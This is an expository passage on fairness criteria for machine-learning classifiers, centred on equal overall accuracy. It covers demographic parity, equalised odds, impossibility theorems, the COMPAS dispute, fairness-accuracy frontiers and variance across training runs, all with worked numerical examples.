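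Verma and Rubin give a less extreme example from real records. They judged a credit classifier equally accurate for men and women, but by their tests it failed equalised odds. The false negative rates were close enough to pass, while the false positive rates were not. A man and a woman whose recorded credit was bad did not have the same chance of a "good" prediction.

### The error that demographic parity forces

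A classifier can satisfy demographic parity even if its accuracy differs widely between groups. An employer can choose carefully in one group and at random in the other, which Makhlouf and colleagues describe as the criterion's "laziness". Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the employer picks exactly the qualified half of one group and a random half of the other. Both groups get offers at the same rate, but accuracy is 100 percent in the first group and about 50 percent in the second.

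Nothing forced the errors in that case, because the base rates were equal. When they differ, demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable. Let TP, FP and FN be the shares of a group that are true positives, false positives and false negatives. The share predicted positive is TP + FP and the base rate is TP + FN, so the first minus the second is FP − FN. The group's error rate is FP + FN, which cannot be smaller than the difference between the two in either direction. Therefore

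error ≥ |share predicted positive − base rate|

with equality when all the group's errors are of one kind.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this as a lemma and build their main theorem on it. Under demographic parity, the share predicted positive is a single number for both groups, and a single number cannot be close to two base rates that are far apart. Its distances from the two must add up to at least the distance between them:

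error₁ + error₂ ≥ |b₁ − b₂|

At least one group therefore has an error rate of half the difference in base rates or more. If the classifier is also equally accurate across groups, both groups have an error rate at least that high. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.2, the error rate is then at least 20 percent in each group, however good the data and the algorithm. The job applicants above have these base rates and an error rate of exactly 20 percent in each group, so no classifier with both properties could be more accurate for them.

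Zhao and Gordon show that their bound is tight using a case where everyone in one group is positive and everyone in the other is negative. A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction meets demographic parity, but it is always right about one group and always wrong about the other. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to 1, which equals the difference in base rates. A classifier that met both demographic parity and equal accuracy would be wrong about half of each group.

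The sum of the two groups' error rates gives both groups the same weight, whatever their size, so it can hide which group has more of the errors relative to its size. Suppose that a minority making up 5 percent of the population has a base rate of 0.6 and the majority has a base rate of 0.2. A classifier can satisfy demographic parity by predicting 20 percent positive in both groups, with no errors in the majority and a 40 percent error rate in the minority. Its overall error rate is only 2 percent. If equal accuracy is also required, the best possible classifier misclassifies 20 percent of each group. This halves the minority's error rate but raises the overall error rate from 2 to 20 percent.

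If 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other are positive, a perfect classifier predicts positives at those same rates. It therefore misses demographic parity by 40 percentage points, although it satisfies equalised odds and is equally accurate for both groups. This is a strong objection to demographic parity if the labels are correct, but a weak one if they are a proxy, such as arrests used to measure crime.

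Relaxing demographic parity lowers the minimum error but does not remove it. Zhao and Gordon show that if the shares predicted positive may differ between groups by some amount, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus that amount. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.2 and an allowed difference of 0.1, a classifier that is equally accurate for both groups still has an error rate of at least 15 percent in each.

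### Does demographic parity bring equal accuracy closer?

Zhao and Gordon argue that it can, and they tested this on the Adult data. They trained a neural network to predict income, then trained it again with an adversary, a second network that predicts a person's sex from the first network's internal features. The more the first network is penalised for the adversary's correct predictions, the less those features reveal about sex.

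| | No adversary | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Accuracy gap (absolute) | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| Men's error rate | 0.195 | 0.236 |
| Women's error rate | 0.080 | 0.124 |

The separate error rates follow from the sum and difference that Zhao and Gordon report. The adversary removed most of the demographic parity gap, and predictions for both men and women became about four points less accurate, so the accuracy gap stayed about the same. It was 0.115 with no adversary, then 0.116, 0.106, 0.106 and 0.112 at four increasing penalties. Zhao and Gordon describe this as a gradual decrease, but without margins of error it is hard to tell from no change.

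Their theoretical argument is that the accuracy gap can be no larger than the sum of three things: the noise in the two groups' labels, the distance between the groups' features, and the disagreement between the best prediction rules for the two groups. An adversary reduces the distance between the features, so they conclude that accuracy must be nearly equal if the label noise and the disagreement are small.

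The bound holds for every classifier, including one that predicts "negative" for everyone. That classifier's error in each group is the group's base rate, so its accuracy gap is the difference in base rates. The three terms must therefore always add up to at least that difference. On the Adult data, the theorem can never guarantee a gap below about 20 points, which is more than the network's gap before any intervention. Where base rates differ, making the groups' features more alike must eventually increase the noise or the disagreement.

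### All three criteria together

Under equalised odds, the shares predicted positive differ between groups by

(b₁ − b₂) × (TPR + TNR − 1)

When base rates differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies demographic parity only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. Positives and negatives are then equally likely to get a positive prediction, so the predictions carry no information about the labels. Equal accuracy further requires the true positive rate to equal the true negative rate, which makes both 0.5. A classifier can therefore meet all three criteria only if it does no better than tossing a fair coin.

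Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, examined combinations of seven fairness criteria for two groups, treating the two halves of equalised odds as separate criteria. They call a combination possible if, for a range of base rates, the cells of the confusion tables can still vary over a range. By that definition, every pair is possible, but only five of the 35 sets of three are, and no set of four is. Equal accuracy can be combined with both halves of equalised odds. It can also be combined with demographic parity, but then no third criterion from their list can be added.

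They label demographic parity with both halves of equalised odds "possible", even though the predictions are then useless whenever base rates differ, which is the sort of case their definition was supposed to exclude. They also label some combinations "impossible" that can hold at a single value. For example, demographic parity, equal accuracy and equal true positive rates can hold together if the true positive rate is exactly one half. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.2, a classifier could find half the positives in each group and have false positive rates of 0 and 0.25 respectively. It would then predict 30 percent positive and be 70 percent accurate in both groups.

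### A formula that tests equalised odds instead

Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, define overall accuracy equality correctly in words, as similar accuracy across groups, but print this formula for it, both in the text and in their summary table:

P(prediction = y | label = y, group a) = P(prediction = y | label = y, group b), for y = positive and y = negative

Conditioning on the true label requires equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, which is equalised odds. Carey and Wu list that criterion separately, two entries earlier. For equal accuracy, the true label belongs to the left of the conditioning bar.

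This mistake, unlike the stray comma in Verma and Rubin's printed formula, yields a sensible criterion, so a program based on it will produce plausible results. The program would incorrectly report that accuracy is equal for the 900 women and 2,200 men on parole and that it is unequal for the job applicants.

Carey and Wu also classify the criterion under "independence", another name for demographic parity. The two differ because a perfect classifier is equally accurate for every group, but its rate of positive predictions in each group equals that group's base rate, so it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

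### Which criterion holds in each example

In the table below, a classifier meets a criterion only if the figures match exactly across groups, whereas a real audit would allow small differences. All eight patterns of "yes" and "no" occur, so a classifier that meets two of the criteria may fail the third.

| Example | Accuracy in the two groups | Equal accuracy | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
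|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, 1,000 women and 1,500 men (Berk and colleagues) | 0.60 and 0.60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, with the men's predictions retuned | 0.60 and 0.733 | No | No | No |
| Parole, 900 women and 2,200 men (Berk and colleagues) | 0.556 and 0.545 | No | No | Yes |
| Failure predicted for a random 30 percent (Berk and colleagues) | 0.59 and 0.38 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring, eight women and eight men (Makhlouf and colleagues) | 0.625 and 0.625 | Yes | No | No |
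| Job offers with opposite errors, base rates 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.80 and 0.80 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Careful choice in one group, random in the other | 1.00 and 0.50 | No | Yes | No |
| Perfect classifier, base rates 0.6 and 0.2 | 1.00 and 1.00 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fair coin, any base rates | 0.50 and 0.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

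## Deciding whether equal accuracy is the right criterion

When base rates differ between groups, no useful classifier meets every fairness criterion, so whoever commissions or audits one has to choose among the criteria. Discussions of that choice often start from two impossibility theorems published in 2016, neither of which is about equal accuracy.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) studied scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. They proved that three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly: the score is calibrated in each group, people with positive labels have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with negative labels.

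The proof takes a few lines. Let s₊ and s₋ be the average scores of a group's positives and negatives, and b its base rate. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

b × s₊ + (1 − b) × s₋ = b

This rearranges to

(1 − b) × s₋ = b × (1 − s₊)

If both groups have the same s₊ and s₋, only one value of b satisfies this equation, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is when every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0, because both sides are then zero for any b. Berk and colleagues paraphrase the conditions on average scores as equal false negative and false positive rates. These rates are the natural counterpart for yes-or-no predictions, but unlike average scores, they depend on a threshold.

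Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, did fix a threshold, and used "predictive parity" for positive predictions only. Let v be the share of positive predictions that are correct. There are then (1 − v)/v false positives for every true positive, which gives

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate

With a positive predictive value of v = 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.6, the false positive rate is 0.40 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, but 0.17 in a group with a base rate of 0.3. So when base rates differ under predictive parity, the groups' false positive rates or false negative rates must also differ, unless every positive prediction is correct.

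### Criteria that can accompany equal accuracy

Both theorems set calibration or predictive parity against equal error rates, and equal accuracy is compatible with either side. Among the five sets of three criteria that Defrance and De Bie found possible, two include equal accuracy. One is the combination with equalised odds described earlier. The other combines equal accuracy with predictive parity for both positive and negative predictions. Here is an invented example of the second set:

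| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 90 |
| False positives | 50 | 10 |
| False negatives | 30 | 70 |
| True negatives | 270 | 630 |
| Base rate | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Negative predictions that are correct | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True positive rate | 0.94 | 0.56 |

The example works because positive and negative predictions are right equally often. Otherwise, accuracy would depend on how many people the classifier predicts positive, and that number has to differ when the base rates do. Defrance and De Bie solved this case numerically and reported that it works for some base rates but not all. The algebra shows that it works for any two base rates strictly between 0 and 1, provided the classifier's accuracy is at least as high as the share of the more common label in each group.

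Equal accuracy can also be required alongside treatment equality, Berk and colleagues' name for an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives. If groups have the same overall error rate and the same ratio between the two kinds of error, they also have the same share of members who are false positives and the same share who are false negatives. This removes much of the ambiguity of equal accuracy, but false negative rates can still differ between groups. If a tenth of each group are false negatives, a classifier misses a sixth of the positives in a group with a base rate of 0.6 and half of them in a group with a base rate of 0.2.

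### Unequal accuracy in the arraignment study

A developer who equalises something else can end up with very unequal accuracy. One example is Berk and colleagues' arraignment study of 13,396 Black and 6,604 white defendants, the source of the base rates quoted earlier. A magistrate would probably detain a defendant whom the algorithm predicted would commit a violent crime, so Berk and colleagues wanted predictions of "no violent arrest" to be equally reliable for both groups. They trained one random forest on the white defendants and another on the Black defendants, then tuned the second until its predictions of "no violent arrest" were correct about as often as the first's. Neither forest used race or postcode as an input.

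| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest within 21 months | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Predictions of "no violent arrest" that were correct | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| False negative rate | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| False positive rate | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Overall accuracy, calculated from the other rows | 0.73 | 0.93 |

Berk and colleagues do not give the last row, but it can be calculated from their figures. For Black defendants it is 0.11 × 0.51 + 0.89 × 0.76 = 0.73, and for white defendants 0.06 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.93. The gap before rounding is about 19 percentage points.

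Nearly all of the accuracy gap comes from false positives. The forest wrongly predicted that about 21 percent of Black defendants would be arrested for violence, compared with 2 percent of white defendants. False negatives made up 5 and 6 percent of the two groups. An accuracy test would rightly have detected this gap, since many of those false positives could have meant unnecessary detention.

Using the same test to choose a replacement would lead to a bad choice. Predicting "no violent arrest" for everyone is more accurate than the forests for both groups, and the gap between the groups is only five points. But this rule identifies none of the people who will be arrested for violence, and identifying them was the purpose of the exercise. When one outcome is rare and matters more than the other, equal accuracy can be useful for spotting problems but a bad goal for choosing a rule.

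### What equal accuracy costs

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study in general how much accuracy must be given up to make gaps between groups smaller. They describe each possible algorithm by its error rates for two groups. One algorithm dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly smaller. The algorithms that no other algorithm dominates form the fairness-accuracy frontier. Which point on it someone chooses can depend on whether they most want to minimize total errors, minimize the worse-off group's error, or make the groups' error rates equal.

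The shape of the frontier depends on the inputs. Liang and colleagues call the inputs group-balanced if each group's best algorithm has a lower error for that group than for the other. Their example is how often a borrower changes address. Frequent moves may signal new jobs among people with high incomes and evictions among people with low incomes, so a rule that predicts well for one group predicts poorly for the other. With group-balanced inputs, moving along the frontier always lowers one group's error and raises the other's. A proposal to narrow the gap by making predictions worse for both groups is then never justified, because a better option exists.

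Otherwise the inputs are group-skewed, meaning that one group gets predictions at least as accurate as the other group's, even from the algorithm that works best for that other group. This can happen when a hospital has better records for its richer patients. On part of the frontier, shrinking the gap between the groups' errors then requires raising both groups' errors.

In one of their examples, half of each group is positive, and the only input is a yes-or-no signal that matches the label for three quarters of group r and two thirds of group b. Following the signal is the best rule for both groups, so the accuracies are 0.75 and 0.67.

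| Rule | Accuracy in group r | Accuracy in group b |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Equal accuracy without using group membership | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal accuracy using group membership | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An algorithm that may not use group membership has to treat the signal the same way in both groups. It can make the accuracies exactly equal only by ignoring the signal, which makes it no more accurate than a coin flip. An algorithm that may use group membership can worsen some of its predictions for group r and leave those for group b unchanged. Both approaches are levelling down, because group b gains nothing. Since both satisfy equal accuracy, a contract that demands it should also set a minimum accuracy for each group.

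Liang and colleagues prove that the last row is typical. When group membership is an input, the worse-off group has its lowest achievable error at every point on the frontier, and the gap can close only if the other group's error rises. They also show that adding group membership to the inputs reduces the worse-off group's error, whichever point on the frontier the designer prefers. A ban on using race or sex can therefore harm the group it is supposed to protect. Some designers control only which inputs another party's algorithm may use. If the remaining inputs are group-balanced, excluding group membership is worse for every such designer. If they are group-skewed, some of these designers may have reason to exclude it.

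Few people would choose the coin in the table, but Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing payoffs in which 31 percent of subjects chose more equal allocations even though everyone got less.

### Algorithms that can be improved for free

All of this applies to algorithms already on the frontier. A deployed algorithm may be well inside it, in which case someone can reduce the gap without giving up any accuracy. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) provides a statistical test for this. The analyst uses one part of the data to search for a better algorithm and the other to check whether it is at least as accurate for each group and has a smaller disparity. The null hypothesis is that no such improvement exists.

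A single split could produce a lucky result, and an analyst could keep re-splitting the data until one did. The test therefore uses several splits and requires their median p-value to be below half the usual level, or 0.025 for a test at the 5 percent level. Auerbach and colleagues prove that this makes the test harder to manipulate than using a single split.

They applied it to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in an intensive care-management programme. They found that the hospital could make the algorithm much fairer without losing accuracy, but they could not establish that greater accuracy was possible without losing fairness. The result matters legally because, in American disparate impact cases, a policy that serves a legitimate need can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would also serve it. The test works with many measures of fairness, so an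 organisation that cares about the accuracy gap should use that gap as the measure. Another approach is to estimate the whole frontier from data, as *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) does, and check whether the current algorithm lies on it.

### Is there a general trade-off?

Equal accuracy requires the groups' accuracies to be equal, not high, so a classifier can meet it by becoming less accurate. In the example with the signal, lowering the accuracies from 0.75 and 0.67 to 0.50 and 0.50 satisfies the criterion but makes the classifier useless. Equalised odds and predictive parity also require only that certain rates be equal. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025), a draft paper on law and regulation, argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, partly because criteria like these are defined by accuracy measures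 and so meeting them cannot reduce accuracy. That conclusion does not follow, because the rates can be made equal by lowering accuracy.

Cofone also draws on research showing that several models can be about equally accurate on the same task but differ in fairness. That is a good reason to look for a better model before accepting any sacrifice, and the hospital study supports doing so. But the research doesn't show that every model has room for improvement.

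Cofone's case is strongest on the question of what the model predicts. Accuracy is always measured against some recorded variable, which may be a poor substitute for what the decision is about. The hospital algorithm, for example, predicted the cost of a patient's care and used that to judge how ill the patient was likely to be. Carey and Wu report that Black patients tend to spend less on care because they face more barriers to getting it. Of the patients the algorithm selected for extra help, 17.7 percent were Black, and correcting the bias would have raised the share to 46.5 percent.

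A classifier can therefore match the records equally often in two groups but be less accurate about the people in one of them. Suppose its predictions match the recorded labels for 90 percent of each group. All the labels are right in one group, but 10 percent are wrong in the other, and the classifier's mismatches are independent of the label errors. In the second group, a prediction is true if it matches a right label or contradicts a wrong one, so the real accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An audit against the records would show no gap, although the real gap is eight percentage points. Making the classifier more accurate about the second group's illnesses could also lower its measured accuracy.

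Cofone is therefore right that a measured loss of accuracy may not be a real loss. But once the label and inputs are fixed, they mathematically determine the frontier between fairness and accuracy, and an algorithm on that frontier cannot become fairer without losing some measured accuracy.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. In the figures below, a medium or high score counts as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend within two years.

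| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| False positive rate | 0.449 | 0.235 |
| False negative rate | 0.280 | 0.477 |
| Positive predictions that were correct | 0.630 | 0.591 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.638 | 0.670 |

ProPublica's main complaint was about COMPAS's error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as risky almost twice as often as white ones, and among those who did, it had rated white defendants as safe far more often. The tool's makers replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. The figures support both sides, and because reoffending rates differ between the groups, an imperfect tool could not have met both standards completely.

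The company also argued for "accuracy equity" in its report on the ground that the AUC, which measures ranking, was the same for both groups. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of positives in a group. If a threshold correctly classifies 90 percent of the positives and 50 percent of the negatives in each of two groups, accuracy is 0.70 where the base rate is 0.5 and 0.58 where it is 0.2, though the scores could have the same AUC in both. An equal AUC is reasonable to report, but it isn't evidence of equal accuracy.

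The last row shows the overall accuracies reported in Dressel and Farid (2018), *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. The gap is 3.2 percentage points in favour of white defendants, and with groups of this size its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 5.2 points. An equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points would return "insufficient information", because the interval extends slightly past the tolerance. With a tolerance of 6 points, COMPAS would pass.

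Passing a test of equal accuracy would not have settled the argument, because the public was arguing about who suffered which kind of error, and overall accuracy does not distinguish between the kinds. The false positive rates differ by 21 points and the false negative rates by 20 points in the opposite direction, and these differences largely cancel in overall accuracy.

### When accuracy is itself the benefit

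The case for equal accuracy is much stronger where people want correct predictions for their own sake. Someone who dictates a message to a phone wants the right words. There is no meaningful positive or negative class, and any wrong word is a nuisance. If the program gets 95 percent of words right for one accent and 80 percent for another, the product is worse for speakers with the second accent, and the accuracy gap measures how much worse it is.

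Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. A difference that large in overall error is informative even without separating the errors by type. But the type of error also matters when someone uses face recognition to grant access or identify suspects. A phone that fails to recognise its owner is annoying, but one that opens for a stranger is insecure, and a false match in a police search could lead to an arrest.

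Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, connect the criteria to theories of equality of opportunity. The theory they associate with the philosopher John Rawls holds that people who are alike in talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. In their version, each person has an actual benefit a from the prediction and a benefit d that the person deserves, and the difference is the person's advantage:

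u = a − d

Equality of opportunity then requires that, among people with the same d, the distribution of u is the same in every group. Different assumptions about a and d produce different criteria:

| Criterion | What people deserve (d) | What they get (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | Whether the prediction is wrong |
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The prediction |
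| Equalised odds | The true label | The prediction |
| Predictive parity | The prediction | The true label |

The last row belongs to a different theory, luck egalitarianism, which allows what a person deserves to depend on the model and compares people by their rank within their own group. Heidari and colleagues argue that anyone who picks a criterion also accepts its assumptions about what people deserve. They do not recommend any one row.

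Equal accuracy rests on the assumption that everyone has the same claim to a correct prediction. This is easy to accept for dictation but harder for hiring, where a qualified applicant has a claim to the job and cares little whether the program was right about other applicants. Heidari and colleagues raise this objection themselves, writing that the criterion "fails to distinguish between errors that are beneficial to the subject" and harmful ones. In their example, a program that sets salaries makes an error whether it pays someone too much or too little.

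Their formula is also odd because they say that a higher a is better for the person, yet for equal accuracy they set a to 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Swapping these values makes no difference if the aim is equality, because groups with equal shares of errors have equal shares of correct predictions. It does matter for the alternative they discuss next, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible and accept whatever inequality remains. With the values as printed, that would mean increasing the number of errors. With the values swapped, it means minimising the higher of the two error rates, which is what Liang and colleagues' Rawlsian designer does. In the example with the signal, this designer would reject the coin and could keep the accuracies of 0.75 and 0.67.

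### Giving the two kinds of error different weights

If one kind of error is worse, the auditor can compare the average cost of errors in each group. With weights w for a false positive and m for a false negative,

cost per person = (w × false positives + m × false negatives) / group size

When w = m = 1, this is the error rate, so ordinary equal accuracy is the special case in which both errors count the same. Applied to the COMPAS figures, the formula gives:

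| Weights (false positive : false negative) | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.362 | 0.330 | +0.032 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.580 | 0.472 | +0.107 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.506 | 0.518 | −0.012 |

The gap more than triples if a false positive (wrongly rating someone as risky) counts twice as much as a false negative (wrongly rating someone as safe). It almost disappears and changes sign if a false positive counts half as much as a false negative, and it is zero when a false negative counts about 1.7 times as much as a false positive. A company that could choose the weights after seeing the data could therefore pass, so the auditor should fix the weights and the tolerance beforehand.

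It also matters whose interests are counted. A false negative may harm a future victim, but it benefits the defendant. Someone who considers only the defendants' interests might count a false positive as a harm of 1 and a false negative as −1. The average harm per defendant is then 0.07 for Black defendants and −0.05 for white defendants. On balance, the errors harmed Black defendants and benefited white defendants, although the two groups' accuracies differed by only three percentage points.

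Berk and colleagues suggest a weighted version that puts the weights on correct predictions instead of errors, and the two are not equivalent. If a true negative counts twice as much as a true positive, a perfect classifier has an average score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 in a group with a base rate of 0.6 and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 in a group with a base rate of 0.2. It would fail the test despite making no errors. Weighting the errors avoids this, because a perfect classifier has a weighted error of zero in every group.

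Weighted and unweighted tests can also disagree about whether a change is an improvement. Take a screening test for a disease in which missing a case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| False alarms | 90 | 60 | 210 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.775 |
| Cost per person | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

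The accuracies are equal at first, but errors harm the second group more than twice as much. Lowering its threshold finds 25 more cases and reduces the overall harm, but adds 150 false alarms. A doctor would probably welcome the change, while an auditor who looked only at accuracy would object because it creates an accuracy gap of 12.5 points.

### Hedden's coins and a reply

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the more radical objection that equal overall error rates are not necessary for fairness, and neither is any other popular statistical criterion except perhaps calibration. In his thought experiment, each person is in one of two rooms and holds a coin with a known bias. An algorithm predicts how each coin will land. It uses the coin's exact bias as the score, predicts heads whenever heads is more likely, and ignores which room the person is in.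 Hedden argues that nobody could call this algorithm unfair, yet it can violate all of these criteria except calibration.

Suppose half of the coins in one room land heads 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent, while in a second room the figures are 60 and 40 percent. The base rate of heads is 50 percent in both rooms, but the algorithm is right 90 percent of the time in the first and 60 percent in the second, because the coins in the second room are harder to predict.

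In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues reply that the coin example leaves out what makes most predictions about people morally difficult. A lender bases its estimate for an applicant on data about other people it considers similar, whereas a coin's bias is a property of the coin itself. A group criterion may be necessary for fairness in predictions like the lender's even if it is not for coins.

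The reply limits what Hedden's example proves about real systems. The algorithm in the thought experiment already has all the information there is, whereas a developer usually doesn't, and has chosen which information to collect and whom to collect it from. An accuracy gap is therefore a good reason to ask whether better data would have helped the less accurately predicted group. But the gap doesn't establish that anyone acted unfairly, and the reply doesn't justify making equal accuracy a strict requirement, because some outcomes may be harder to predict in one group for reasons that no developer controls.

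### Questions to ask before adopting it

1. Who bears the cost of each kind of error, and are the costs similar? If they are not, ask for the false positives and false negatives separately, or agree on weights before anyone sees the results.

2. What does the label record? For medical costs, arrests or a manager's ratings, someone should check a sample against better evidence in each group. Equal accuracy about a label that is wrong more often in one group has little value.

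3. How accurate is the most obvious rule? An auditor should compare each group's accuracy with the share of its commoner label. A classifier that does worse than always predicting that label may still be useful, but overall accuracy is then the wrong measure of its usefulness.

4. What could a person reasonably complain about? Someone whom a bank rejects although she would have repaid has a complaint about the true positive rate. Someone whom a court detains on a prediction of violence may ask how often such predictions are right. Someone whose speech a program keeps misunderstanding has a complaint about accuracy.

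5. What would the organisation do to close a gap? It should state the minimum accuracy it will accept for every group, and whether the law allows it to use group membership.

6. What is the alternative? Berk and colleagues insist on comparing a risk assessment with current practice. If judges or loan officers already decide less accurately for one group, a classifier with a smaller gap may be an improvement even though it fails the test. That comparison requires measuring the human decisions on the same cases.

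## Testing a training procedure instead of a single classifier

A learning algorithm can return a different classifier each time it runs, so testing one classifier measures only one of the accuracy gaps that the training procedure could have produced. The result depends on the sample of training data and on random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The random seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator, controls both choices.

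Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a trained model, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that made it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training text. They used each version in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested the program on 720 sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was about 63 percent with every version, but the correlation between the program's gender bias for an occupation and the occupation's gender make-up ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Someone with only one of the 25 versions could have reported almost no stereotyping or a lot of it. A claim about a procedure therefore requires testing more than one of the models it produces.

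### Accuracy equality in expectation

Saig and Rosenfeld state the criterion for a learning algorithm A at a population state p, the list of the groups' shares among current users. A(p) stands for training on data from that population, h for the classifier that comes out, and acc_k(h) for its accuracy in group k. The algorithm satisfies accuracy equality in expectation if, for any two groups j and k that are present in the population,

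mean of acc_j(h) over h drawn from A(p) = mean of acc_k(h) over h drawn from A(p)

The mean covers every classifier the algorithm might return, each weighted by its probability. The definition includes p because the training data depends on the mix of users, so an algorithm can satisfy the criterion for one mix and fail it for another. Saig and Rosenfeld use the mean to represent an average over time for a service that keeps retraining. This works only while the mix stays the same.

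For two groups, Chen and colleagues had already published an equivalent measure in 2018, which they called the expected discrimination level:

expected discrimination level = | mean over training sets of (cost in group 0 − cost in group 1) |

The cost can be a false positive rate, a false negative rate, or the zero-one cost, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The average zero-one cost is the error rate, or one minus accuracy, so with this cost the level is zero exactly when the two groups' expected accuracies are equal. Chen and colleagues used the measure to split a gap into bias, variance and noise. They averaged only over training sets and assumed that each set produces a single classifier, whereas Saig and Rosenfeld also average over the randomness of the learning process.

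Both versions average across runs before comparing the groups or taking an absolute value, so a gap that favours one group in one run can cancel a gap that favours the other group in another run.

### What an expected gap of zero permits

Suppose five training runs produce classifiers with accuracy gaps of +6, −4, +5, −5 and −2 percentage points, where a positive gap means the classifier is more accurate for group 1. The mean gap is zero, but each classifier is at least 2 points more accurate for one group than for the other, and the mean absolute gap is 22 / 5 = 4.4 points.

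The two kinds of average are linked by an identity:

mean squared gap = (expected gap)² + variance of the gap

For the five runs, the mean squared gap is (36 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 4) / 5 = 21.2, and all of it is variance. Accuracy equality in expectation requires the first term on the right to be zero and places no limit on the second. Here are the five runs beside two invented procedures that always return the same gap:

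| Procedure | Expected gap | Variance | Mean absolute gap | Runs with a gap over 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five runs | 0 | 21.2 | 4.4 | 80% |
| Always +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Always +4.4 | +4.4 | 0 | 4.4 | 100% |

Only the five runs meet the criterion, although the procedure that always gives +1 would treat the groups more equally in any given deployment. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) similarly warns that the average disparities it reports from thousands of models may not be the disparity of any individual model.

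Anyone who cares about the individual classifiers can add a further requirement. A limit of, say, two points on the mean absolute gap treats gaps of +5 and −5 points as equally bad, and it also keeps the expected gap within two points. A regulator who will test each deployed model might prefer to limit the share of runs with a gap over three points, for example to 5 percent. That share shows how many models would fail the test, but it counts a gap of four points the same as a gap of forty.

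The sign of the gap is still worth reporting. The five runs and the procedure that always gives +4.4 have the same mean absolute gap, but only the second consistently disadvantages one group. A developer might fix the first by making training more stable, but that would not fix the second.

### A new draw for each decision, or one draw for a year

Whether an expected gap of zero is good enough depends on how often the organisation draws a new classifier. Suppose a bank keeps all five classifiers and picks one at random for each applicant, which makes the system a randomised classifier. If its average accuracy is 85 percent in both groups and it decides on 100,000 people in each, the realised gap will usually be within 0.3 points of zero. Accuracy equality in expectation then amounts to ordinary overall accuracy equality.

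But two people with identical applications could get different answers on the same day, and someone the bank had rejected could keep applying until they got a more favourable classifier. Some fairness methods randomise deliberately, such as the training method of Agarwal and colleagues, which returns a randomised classifier. Chen and colleagues consider methods that randomise predictions ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

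Suppose the bank draws one classifier each January and uses it all year. If it draws the one with a gap of +6, everyone in group 2 who applies that year gets less accurate predictions. Next year's classifier may favour group 2, but that doesn't help the people the bank has already turned down. Even over five independent yearly draws, with a variance of 21.2, the average gap would typically still be about two points from zero.

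A vendor who fits one model per client has the same problem across clients, since some will receive a model with a gap of +6 and others one with a gap of −5. Each client is responsible for its own model and can hardly justify the gap to its applicants by pointing to an opposite gap in another client's model. Zhang and Chu cite a legal argument by Cooper, Frankle and De Sa that machine learning doesn't fit the idea of "code as law", because one program yields a distribution of outcomes.

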